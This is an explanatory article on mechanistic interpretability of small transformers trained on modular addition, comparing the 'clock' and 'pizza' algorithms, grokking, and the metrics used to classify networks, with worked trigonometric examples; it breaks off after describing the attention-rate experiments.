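# Clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition: can we predict which one a network learns?

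## Modular addition, small transformers and the prediction problem

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p = 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, the remainder when 13 is divided by 12. Small neural networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's weights and internal values to work out how it computes. Two networks can give the same answer on every input but reach it by different internal steps, so accuracy doesn't show which steps a network uses. The prediction problem is to find out what determines those steps and whether they can be predicted before training.

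### The task

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiments behind most of the dispute, using p = 59. The inputs a and b each run from 0 to 58, which makes 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. For 20 and 45, the sum is 65, so the answer is 65 − 59 = 6. The researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the pairs, about 2,785, and used the remaining 696 or so to check whether a network had learned to add or had only memorized the training answers.

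Each input is a separate symbol, or token, with no digits and no order, so the network isn't given the information that 21 follows 20. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared tasks of this kind to a sudoku, because the answers form a square table with some cells blank and the network has to fill the blanks from the pattern in the rest. Stored answers don't help with a blank cell, so high accuracy on the held-out pairs is good evidence that the network has found some rule, though it doesn't show which one.

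### One pair through a one-layer transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), mixes those vectors and computes a score for each possible output. The standard transformer in Zhong and colleagues' experiments has one layer.

The network first looks up each token's embedding, which is the token's row in a learned table. Each row has 128 numbers, which is the network's width. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks whether the token comes first or second.

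Attention then combines the two vectors. The network reads its answer off at the second position, where each of four attention heads computes two positive weights, one per token, that add up to 1. If x₁ and x₂ are the vectors for 20 and 45 and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, the head outputs M(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where M is a learned matrix. The network adds the four outputs to x₂. The weights depend on the tokens, so a head might use 0.7 and 0.3 for this pair and 0.3 and 0.7 for another. Its output therefore contains products of two quantities computed from the inputs, whereas most of the network's other operations only add and rescale. If the experimenter fixes the weights as equal for every pair, which is called constant attention, those products disappear and the attention step only adds the two tokens' vectors.

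The result passes to 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function is called ReLU, and it gives the network a second nonlinear step besides attention. Another matrix maps the 512 outputs back to 128 numbers, which the network adds to the vector it already had. A last matrix turns the sum into 59 logits, one score per possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit, so it gets this pair right if that answer is 6.

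Training sets the values in all these tables and matrices, roughly 210,000 weights. The training loss rises when the network gives less probability to the right answers for the training pairs, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Under random initialisation, the weights start as random numbers, so runs with different random seeds start with different weights. The network has about 75 weights for every training pair, so very many weight settings fit the data, and they may not all compute the answers in the same way.

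### Why the inputs end up on circles

In arithmetic modulo 59, counting up from 58 leads back to 0, just as going all the way around a circle leads back to the start. We can therefore represent an input t as the point on the unit circle at angle 2πkt/p, with coordinates (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)). Adding a and b then corresponds to adding their angles. Full turns don't change the resulting point, just as multiples of p don't change the sum modulo p.

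The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the inputs are arranged like the hours on a 59-hour clock face. With k = 17, each step from one number to the next covers 17/59 of a turn, which changes the order around the circle. Seven steps make two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn, so the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. Because 59 is prime, every k from 1 to 58 puts each input at a different point. Frequencies k and 59 − k describe the same circle run in opposite directions, so there are 29 distinct frequencies.

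Training can easily put cosines into a network that only multiplies, adds and cuts off at zero, because the network doesn't have to compute them. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) explained in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that the embedding is a lookup table with one entry per token, so training can write any list of values into it, including the values of a wave.

Zhong and colleagues found these circular embeddings by projecting the trained embeddings onto pairs of the directions in which they vary most. Only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers passed a strict test of circularity, and some of the others arranged their inputs along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The terms "clock" and "pizza" describe the circular networks, so any rate given for either algorithm is a share of that group.

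A network with circles usually has several at once. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained why with a network trained on p = 113. Suppose a network scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The right answer gets 1, the maximum. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, so the right answer leads by less than 0.002. At k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990. When the two waves are added, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one about 0.01. An answer wrong by 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these frequencies, but a third wave at k = 52 lowers its total. The waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

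In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied how many frequencies a network needs. They proved that if an idealised network sums waves at randomly chosen frequencies, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones by a comfortable margin. The counts they measured in trained networks closely fitted a logarithmic curve.

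Extra circles also compensate for each other's errors. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a constant-attention network's embedding to one circle, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, whereas with three circles it answered 91.4% correctly.

### From delayed generalisation to a second algorithm

Interest in the task began when Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic and other operations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, the network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It had very little success on held-out examples until 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master them. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking". The long delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough; with more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more nearly together.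 They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the points formed a ring, which was the first hint of a mechanism.

Nanda and Lieberum published an account of what such a network computes in August 2022, and the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues set it out in full. Their main network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. It used five frequencies and combined the sines and cosines of a and b through the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowered the loss on held-out pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

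This account also made the delay much less mysterious. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training, measured in epochs (passes through the training data). The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 epochs. It then built up the general method until epoch 9,400, with no visible gain on held-out pairs, and removed the memorised answers by about epoch 14,000. Held-out accuracy jumped only in that last phase. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes grokking in these terms.

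Grokking does not always require weight decay, though weight decay speeds up generalisation and may be necessary in some set-ups. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other restraint on the weights. However, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking in a two-layer network without attention, trained by plain gradient descent with no such restraint. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their million-step run. Gromov's network contained periodic weights like those in the transformers, so such weights do not depend on attention.

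Nanda and colleagues had checked their account on other random seeds, depths and primes. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention. In a transformer with ordinary attention, they confirmed signs of the known method, which they named the "clock". In an otherwise similar network with constant attention, they reported a different method, the "pizza", which averages the two embeddings where the clock multiplies parts of them. Both networks reached perfect accuracy. Two years later, McCracken and colleagues disputed this distinction, arguing that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm.

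### Predicting answers and predicting mechanism

Once a network scores 100% on all 3,481 pairs, anyone can predict its output without examining its internals, by adding the inputs and taking the remainder. This prediction is fairly safe even before training, since most of Zhong and colleagues' runs reached 100% on the held-out pairs. They discarded the runs that did not. For other tasks, it is harder to predict whether a network will generalise. Power and colleagues found that theirs never did on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their training budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from, and Gromov wrote that it was unclear how to tell beforehand which functions a given architecture would learn.

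Predicting the mechanism is a separate problem, and success at the first gives little help with it. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in random seed. All five learned to add, and all five used the same trigonometric method, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used (p = 113) |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
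| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

As far as Nanda and Lieberum could tell, which frequencies a network learns is arbitrary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses networks that start from very small random weights and use a squaring function in place of ReLU. It concludes that a few components of a neuron's starting weights fully determine the frequency it ends up with, so in this simplified setting one could predict the frequencies before training.

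Predicting which frequencies a network will learn does not predict which algorithm it will use, because swapping one frequency for another relabels the points on the circle but leaves the procedure unchanged. The weights can still differ greatly. In reply to a comment on the 2022 post, Nanda noted that the solutions for the 56 possible frequencies lie far apart in weight space, and that reordering neurons does not turn one into another. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and use the same method, so a prediction about mechanism has to specify the level at which it applies. The dispute over clock and pizza is about the procedure, regardless of which frequencies the network uses.

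Two networks that give the same answers by different procedures can behave differently once someone modifies them. When Zhong and colleagues reduced two trained networks to single circles, the accuracy of the constant-attention network dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, while that of the ordinary network did not vary with a − b. This difference was not visible in the accuracy of the intact networks.

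Explaining a mechanism is also different from forecasting it. Nanda and colleagues could trace the five frequencies through training because they already knew, from the finished network, which five to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. A forecast has to name the mechanism in advance, using the set-up or at most the first part of a run. It could be based on the architecture (above all how strongly the network uses attention, and how wide it is), the volume of weight settings that implement each solution, the simplicity of each solution, or the course that training takes from its random start.

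## How the clock and the pizza compute a sum

The clock and the pizza both start from circular embeddings, with a at (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)), where w = 2πk/p is the angle between successive inputs. Both finish by comparing a computed vector with the point for each candidate answer c. They differ in how they compute that vector from the points for a and b.

### The clock

The clock has to add two angles when it has only their cosines and sines. The angle-addition identities from school trigonometry do this:

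cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The two left-hand sides are the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b), which is the point for the sum.

The network then scores each candidate c by taking the dot product of the computed point and the point for c, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results.

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

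This is the clock's logit, which is largest at the right answer. The scoring step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so training can store them in the output matrix.

As an example, we can add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, where each hour is 30°. 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866. The second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1.

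### Why the clock needs products, and where they come from

Each term on the right of the two identities multiplies something computed from a by something computed from b. A network can't replace these products with sums. If it could only add a contribution from a to a contribution from b, the logit for each candidate c would be f_c(a) + g_c(b). For any fixed a, as b runs through all p values, the right answer also runs through all p values, and so does the answer that is one too high. Summed over all pairs (a, b), the contributions from a therefore have the same total for the right answers as for the answers that are one too high. The same holds for the contributions from b. So the right answer can't have the higher logit on every pair, because then its total would be higher too.

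Attention can compute the products because its weights depend on the tokens. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.5 + 0.2·cos(wb). The first token's vector contains cos(wa), so the head's output contains 0.5·cos(wa) + 0.2·cos(wa)·cos(wb), and the second term is one of the products the clock uses. Real attention weights are not exact cosines, so a real head only approximates such terms.

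*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) identifies the same step as the natural place to look for these products in a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images.

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, attention did only part of the multiplying. Two of its four heads approximately computed sums of terms, each containing a product of at most two sines or cosines. The other two heads mainly scaled up the embeddings. Each head worked at a single frequency, so the first two could supply products for at most two of the network's five frequencies, and the ReLU neurons must have computed the rest. Most of the neurons behaved like multipliers. For 433 of the 512, a sum of such products at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the fitted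 sums raised the loss by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues also found the trigonometric identities in the network. At frequency 14, one combination of neuron outputs was roughly 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The cosine identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these differ in size by about 2%. For each of the ten combinations they checked, a single term in cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. This is strong evidence that the network computed the angle sum, but it does not show how neurons that only cut off negative values could multiply.

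### The pizza

The pizza averages the two embeddings, which constant attention can do because averaging needs only addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the clock as needing second-order terms, which multiply the two embeddings together, and the pizza's combined vector as linear in the embeddings.

Two more school identities give the coordinates of the midpoint:

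cos x + cos y = 2·cos((x − y)/2)·cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2·cos((x − y)/2)·sin((x + y)/2)

Setting x = wa and y = wb and dividing by two gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket is a point on the unit circle at angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle of the answer. The factor in front determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. It depends only on the difference between the inputs, and is near 1 or −1 when the inputs are close together on the circle and near 0 when they are almost opposite. A negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre from the point in the bracket.

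The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, the line for the answer 1 runs through 15° and 195°. The midpoint of 12 + 1 is at 15°, 0.97 from the centre. The midpoint of 11 + 2 is also at 15°, but 0.71 from the centre, and the midpoint of 7 + 6 is at 195°. The points nearer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices. Together, the twelve answers divide the disc into 24 slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

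To read the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling turns w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b), and it also removes the problem of the negative factor, because a half turn doubled is a full turn. The result is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

and the same dot product as in the clock gives the pizza's logit:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer still has the highest logit, but its margin shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle.

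For 10 + 3, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15° and 0.259 from the centre. The formula gives the same point. Its factor is cos(105°) = −0.259 and its half-angle is 195°, and the minus sign rotates the point by 180° to 15°. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the angle for 1.

### Doubling an angle with ReLUs

A single ReLU can't double an angle, but two ReLUs can produce an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues showed that absolute values are enough, because

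|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The exact relation is cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t, which factors into (|cos t| − |sin t|)·(|cos t| + |sin t|). The second factor always lies between 1 and about 1.41, so the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| always has the right sign. It is exact at every multiple of 45° and otherwise too close to zero, by at most 0.17.

If the midpoint (x, y) has length L and direction t, then |x| − |y| is L·(|cos t| − |sin t|), which is roughly L·cos 2t. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2, which is roughly L·sin 2t. L·cos 2t and L·sin 2t are the coordinates of the doubled vector. Approximating them takes four absolute values, so eight neurons are enough for one circle.

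For 10 + 3, the first coordinate is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183 and the second is 0.224 − 0.129 = 0.095. The vector (0.183, 0.095) points to about 27°, whereas exact doubling would give 30°. The nearest hour is still 1. The scores for some of the candidates are:

| Candidate answer | Clock | Pizza, exact | Pizza, eight ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.224 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.259 | 0.206 |
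| 2 | 0.866 | 0.224 | 0.174 |
| 7 | −1.000 | −0.259 | −0.206 |

All three methods choose 1. The clock's answer leads by 0.134, the exact pizza's by 0.035 and the eight-neuron pizza's by 0.023. The numbers 10 and 3 are five hours apart on the dial, so this pair is fairly hard for the pizza.

Trained networks use more neurons than this. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a pizza network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through ReLU layers. For one circle, 44 neurons doubled the angle. When they fed points of the unit circle at angle t into these neurons, one output coordinate closely followed 8·cos(2t + 2), which doubles the angle and adds a fixed scale and rotation.

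A network could read the midpoint in other ways, such as by taking the absolute value of its dot product with the direction wc/2, which also peaks on the right line. Zhong and colleagues rarely saw this method in trained networks. They proved that any symmetric function that adds multiples of the sines and cosines of the two inputs must contain the distance factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so they treated this factor, rather than any particular arrangement of ReLUs, as the sign of a pizza algorithm.

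### Opposite inputs and the remedies for them

The pizza fails when its two inputs are an antipodal pair, meaning that they sit at opposite points of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 are opposite, and so are 9 and 3. Both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0). The answers are different, since 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 0, but after averaging the network has the same vector for both pairs, and no choice of later weights can separate them. The clock still works on these pairs. For 10 + 4, its two identities give 0.5 and 0.866, the point at 60°, which is 2.

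When p is odd, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the closest pairs are 29/59 of a turn apart, and their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. The right answer's lead shrinks in the same proportion, so small errors elsewhere in the network can lead to a wrong answer.

Adding more circles helps, because inputs that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had its three main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The pizza formula gives these distance factors for the three differences a − b that cause the most trouble:

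| Difference a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Each difference gives almost no signal on one circle. The other two circles reduce this problem, but they don't always compensate well and may not remove it. At a difference of 10, for example, almost all the signal comes from frequency 17, and on a single circle the right answer's score exceeds its neighbour's by at most 0.6%.

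Zhong and colleagues found a second remedy in the same network. Each of the three main circles had a partner at double its frequency, which they called an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between any two inputs, so inputs half a turn apart on the main circle coincide on the partner. The partner is therefore most informative for the pairs on which the main circle fails.

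The partner's arithmetic is simpler than the main pizza's. Its midpoint is cos(w(a − b))·(cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))), where w still belongs to the main circle. The angle is already w(a + b), so it needs no doubling and no ReLU. The network takes the dot product with the point for c and reverses the sign:

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When the inputs are opposite, meaning w(a − b) is half a turn, the first factor is +1 and the partner counts towards the right answer. When the inputs are equal, the factor is −1 and the partner counts against the right answer, but the main pizza is strongest there. The partner could not solve the task alone, because it only adds a term in a to a term in b. By the argument about totals above, such a sum can count towards the right answer on some pairs only if it counts against it on others.

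The combination depends less on a − b than either pizza does alone. The main pizza alone multiplies the right answer's score by 1 for equal inputs, 0.71 for inputs a quarter-turn apart and 0 for opposite inputs. If the partner has a quarter of the main pizza's strength, these factors become 0.75, 0.71 and 0.25. This much weaker dependence makes the logits look more like a clock's.

### Two trained networks

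Zhong and colleagues based their case on two trained networks. Model A has constant attention and, on their account, uses the pizza algorithm. Model B has ordinary attention and uses the clock algorithm. The opening sentence of their fourth section swaps the two names, but their measurements clearly show which model is which.

Zhong and colleagues first looked at the logit of the correct answer for each of the 3,481 pairs. This logit should depend on a − b under the pizza formula but not under the clock formula. In Model A, pairs with the same a − b had roughly the same correct logit, while pairs with different values of a − b often had different ones. Model B showed no such pattern. They later based one of their two metrics for classifying networks on this contrast.

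A full network adds several circles together, which blurs the pattern, so they also examined one circle at a time. This procedure, circle isolation, replaces the embedding table with a version that keeps only one pair of the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The rest of the network stays as training left it. Each of Model A's main circles then produced a full set of 59 × 59 × 59 logits, which the researchers compared with both formulas:

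| Model A, isolated circle | Variance explained by the clock formula | Variance explained by the pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The clock formula would explain much of the variance in Model A's logits even if the model used only the pizza algorithm. The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is never negative, so they rise and fall together. If logits followed either formula exactly, the other would still explain 8/π², or about 81%, of their variance. Model A's 75% on the clock formula is therefore about what a pure pizza would give, and doesn't mean that the model is three-quarters a clock. Its 99% on the pizza formula is more informative, because a pure clock would score only about 81%.

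Accuracy after isolation supports the same conclusion. Model A reached 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, whereas Model B reached 100% with three. The formulas explain this difference and why only Model A's accuracy varied with a − b. Both follow from the fact that only the pizza has pairs on which a circle carries almost no signal.

The correct logits from Model B's isolated circles varied with a + b, although the clock formula gives every pair the same correct logit. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that Model B computes the angle sum almost perfectly but converts it into logits less accurately once the other circles are removed. All pairs with the same sum would then share the same error. They did not test this conjecture.

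When Zhong and colleagues isolated the accompanying pizzas, the partner formula explained about 97% to 98% of the variance in the logits, so these pizzas do compute what the algebra requires. But they contribute little to the finished network. Alone they gave 16.7% accuracy, and removing them from Model A lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Keeping only the three main circles gave 91.4%, and Zhong and colleagues do not explain why this is lower than 99.7%. It may be because keeping only the circles also deletes the small remaining parts of the embedding, which removing the pizzas leaves in place.

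The partners mattered more early in training. After 600 epochs, removing one from a constant-attention network lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the partners form early to compensate for the main circles' weak pairs, and that weight decay shrinks the partners once they are no longer needed.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the ReLU layer of a constant-attention transformer and compared the outputs with the formula, which established that the transformer doubles the angle. The two-term approximation showed that ReLUs can double an angle, but a trained layer has hundreds of neurons with different weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how those neurons work together. They trained constant-attention transformers on addition modulo 59 and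 closely studied one that used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Nearly every neuron in this network worked at a single frequency. Leaving out its overall scale, a neuron with frequency k received

cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is the neuron's phase, an angle that training had set separately for each neuron. After the ReLU, the neuron contributed to the logit of each candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase on the output side was almost exactly twice the phase on the input side, and the phases of the neurons at one frequency were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

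This doubled phase doubles the angle. When the factor in front is positive, a neuron responds most strongly if w(a + b)/2 equals −φ, so it detects midpoints in one direction. It most strongly supports the candidate for which wc equals −2φ, the answer at twice that angle. If the factor is negative and the midpoint lies on the opposite side, the neurons whose phase is half a turn greater respond instead. Their output phase is a full turn greater, so they support the same answer.

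Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral, which is the area under a curve. Numerical integration estimates an area by adding thin rectangles, and here each neuron supplies one: the height comes from its response and its output wave, and the width from the size of its weights. The curve that the neurons approximate has a known area:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

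where φ runs once around the circle. To see why, write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into cos(2θ)·cos(w(a + b − c)) plus sin(2θ)·sin(w(a + b − c)). The sine part has equal positive and negative areas, so it cancels. The area under ReLU(cos θ)·cos(2θ) is 2/3, which leaves the right-hand side. Restoring the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| gives the pizza's logit.

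The eight-neuron pizza described earlier computes the same sum with eight rectangles, at phases 45° apart. Its answer for 10 + 3 pointed to 27° because eight rectangles give a coarse estimate. The same calculation with sixteen evenly spaced neurons gives 30.3°.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons' sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also computed a guaranteed upper bound on this error from the weights, without running every input. The bound was much looser, at 48% to 70%, but it is enough to show that the integral describes something real in the layer.

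The account also holds for many other networks, though not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 networks gave 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 82% of the pairs all the integration errors were below 10%. Only 54 of the 100 networks met the researchers' test for evenly spread phases.

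When Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas to the complete logits of their main network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. This result is puzzling because the network has constant attention and so should have been a pizza.

To find the cause, they split the ReLU into two halves, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute-value half's contribution fitted the pizza formula at 99% and the clock formula at 85%. The layer was therefore using the pizza algorithm, and something else was changing the total. The other half, x/2, is linear, so it can only add a term that depends on a to one that depends on b. In this network it carried weaker waves at double each neuron's main frequency. Neurons at frequency 12 also had a wave at 24, and those at 22 had one at 15, which is the same circle as 44 run backwards. Their phases gave these waves' contribution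 the form −cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the accompanying pizza's formula. This contribution made the total much more even by raising the right answer's score on nearly opposite pairs and lowering it on close ones. Across the other seeds, about 84% of neurons had a second wave at double their main frequency.

These results are compatible with the 99% that Zhong and colleagues reported for Model A, because isolating one circle removes its partner at double the frequency and leaves only the pizza. Zhong and colleagues also used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the partners, they should survive better at 0.01, though neither group tested this directly. Either way, clock-like logits in a complete network don't prove that it multiplies its embeddings in attention.

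A ReLU layer can also avoid the weak pairs altogether. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses networks of simple neurons, each of which receives the sum of a cosine wave in a and a cosine wave in b, with separate random phases. If the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. In the pizza, both inputs share a phase, so an opposite pair cancels in every neuron at that frequency. Separate phases give each neuron different weak pairs, so averaging over many neurons removes the dependence on a − b. The logit becomes proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's formula, even though the network has no attention and adds its inputs before the ReLU.

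## The view that attention and width select between two algorithms

Model A has constant attention and Model B has ordinary attention, which suggests that attention determines the algorithm, but two networks are too few to establish this. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained many transformers with designs between these two, classified each one automatically, and looked for the point where the algorithm changes. They concluded that networks learn the pizza algorithm when the linear layers dominate and the clock algorithm when attention dominates, and that in wider networks the change occurs at a higher attention rate.

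### Gradient symmetricity

Changing the embedding of a slightly changes the logit for each answer c, and so does changing the embedding of b. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the vector of these rates of change, one for each number in the embedding. Gradient symmetricity measures how alike the two gradients are:

s = average over (a, b, c) in S of sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

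Q_abc is the logit for c on inputs a and b, and E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. Cosine similarity, written sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. To save computing time, S was a random sample of 100 of the 59³ = 205,379 possible triples.

A pizza network computes its logits from the sum E_a + E_b, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect. The gradients with respect to the two embeddings are therefore equal, and s = 1.

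For the clock, we can work out the gradients from its formula. If (x, y) are the coordinates of a point on the circle, the logit is

Q_abc = (x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b)·x_c + (x_a·y_b + y_a·x_b)·y_c

The gradient with respect to E_a is (x_b·x_c + y_b·y_c, x_b·y_c − y_b·x_c), which is the unit vector at angle w(c − b). The gradient with respect to E_b is the unit vector at angle w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)). For 10 + 3 = 1 on the 12-hour clock, the gradients point to 300° and 90°, and their similarity is −0.87. Over all pairs, the positive and negative values cancel, so an ideal clock has s = 0.

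Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model B is clearly not a pizza on this measure, but an ideal clock would score zero. Sampling only 100 triples doesn't explain the gap, because for an ideal clock with three equal circles it would typically shift the average by only about 0.04. The gap may arise because Model B's ReLU neurons do part of the multiplying, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed.

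In constant-attention networks, a high score follows almost directly from the architecture. Zhong and colleagues wrote out what reaches the ReLU layer of such a network:

y = x₂ + A(x₁ + x₂)

Here A combines the learned matrices of the four heads. Without the separate x₂, which bypasses attention, the two gradients would be equal whatever the ReLU layer computed. Model A's 99.37% is therefore good evidence that it adds its embeddings, but weak evidence about what it computes from the sum. The constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues studied should also score high, even though its complete logits fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula.

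### Distance irrelevance

The second metric uses only the logits of the right answers, one for each of the 3,481 pairs:

q = [ (1/p) · Σ_d std(L_{i,i+d} over all i) ] / std(L_{i,j} over all i and j)

L_{i,j} is the logit of the correct answer to i + j, and std is the standard deviation. The numerator is the standard deviation of the correct logits across the 59 pairs with the same difference d, averaged over all 59 differences. The denominator is the standard deviation of the correct logits across all pairs.

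In a pure pizza, the correct logit depends only on the difference between the inputs, so pairs with the same difference have the same logit, the numerator is zero, and q = 0. If the difference does not affect the logit, q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. If the spread is similar at every difference, q² is the share of the variance not explained by the difference, or about 3% for Model A and 72% for Model B. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for a pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a clock.

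Distance irrelevance, q, is undefined for an ideal clock, because its correct logits are all equal and both standard deviations in the ratio are zero. For a real clock, q therefore describes the pattern of the network's departures from the clock formula, regardless of their size. If a network's correct logits varied by just 1%, and that variation depended only on a − b, its q would be as low as that of a network whose logits followed the full pizza formula.

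When the metrics conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza, and gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock. In their runs, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the two metrics rarely disagreed about pizzas. The metrics may separate the architectures less well in general, because *On the geometry and topology of representations* re-measured both metrics in 2025 and found that their values overlapped substantially between constant-attention and ordinary networks.

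### The attention rate and the training runs

To move gradually from Model A to Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting α, the attention rate. They replaced each head's attention matrix with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

In this formula, M is the head's table of attention weights, with one row per position, and J is a table of the same size filled with ones. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary attention, and α = 0 gives constant attention. At α = 0.5, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two tokens become 0.85 and 0.65.

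They ran three sets of experiments, drawing a new attention rate at random for each run:

| Experiment | Layers | Width | Attention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 1 | 128 | 0 to 1 |
| Varying width | 1 | 32 to 512 | 0 to 1 |
| Deeper networks | 2 to 4 | 128 | 0 to 1 |

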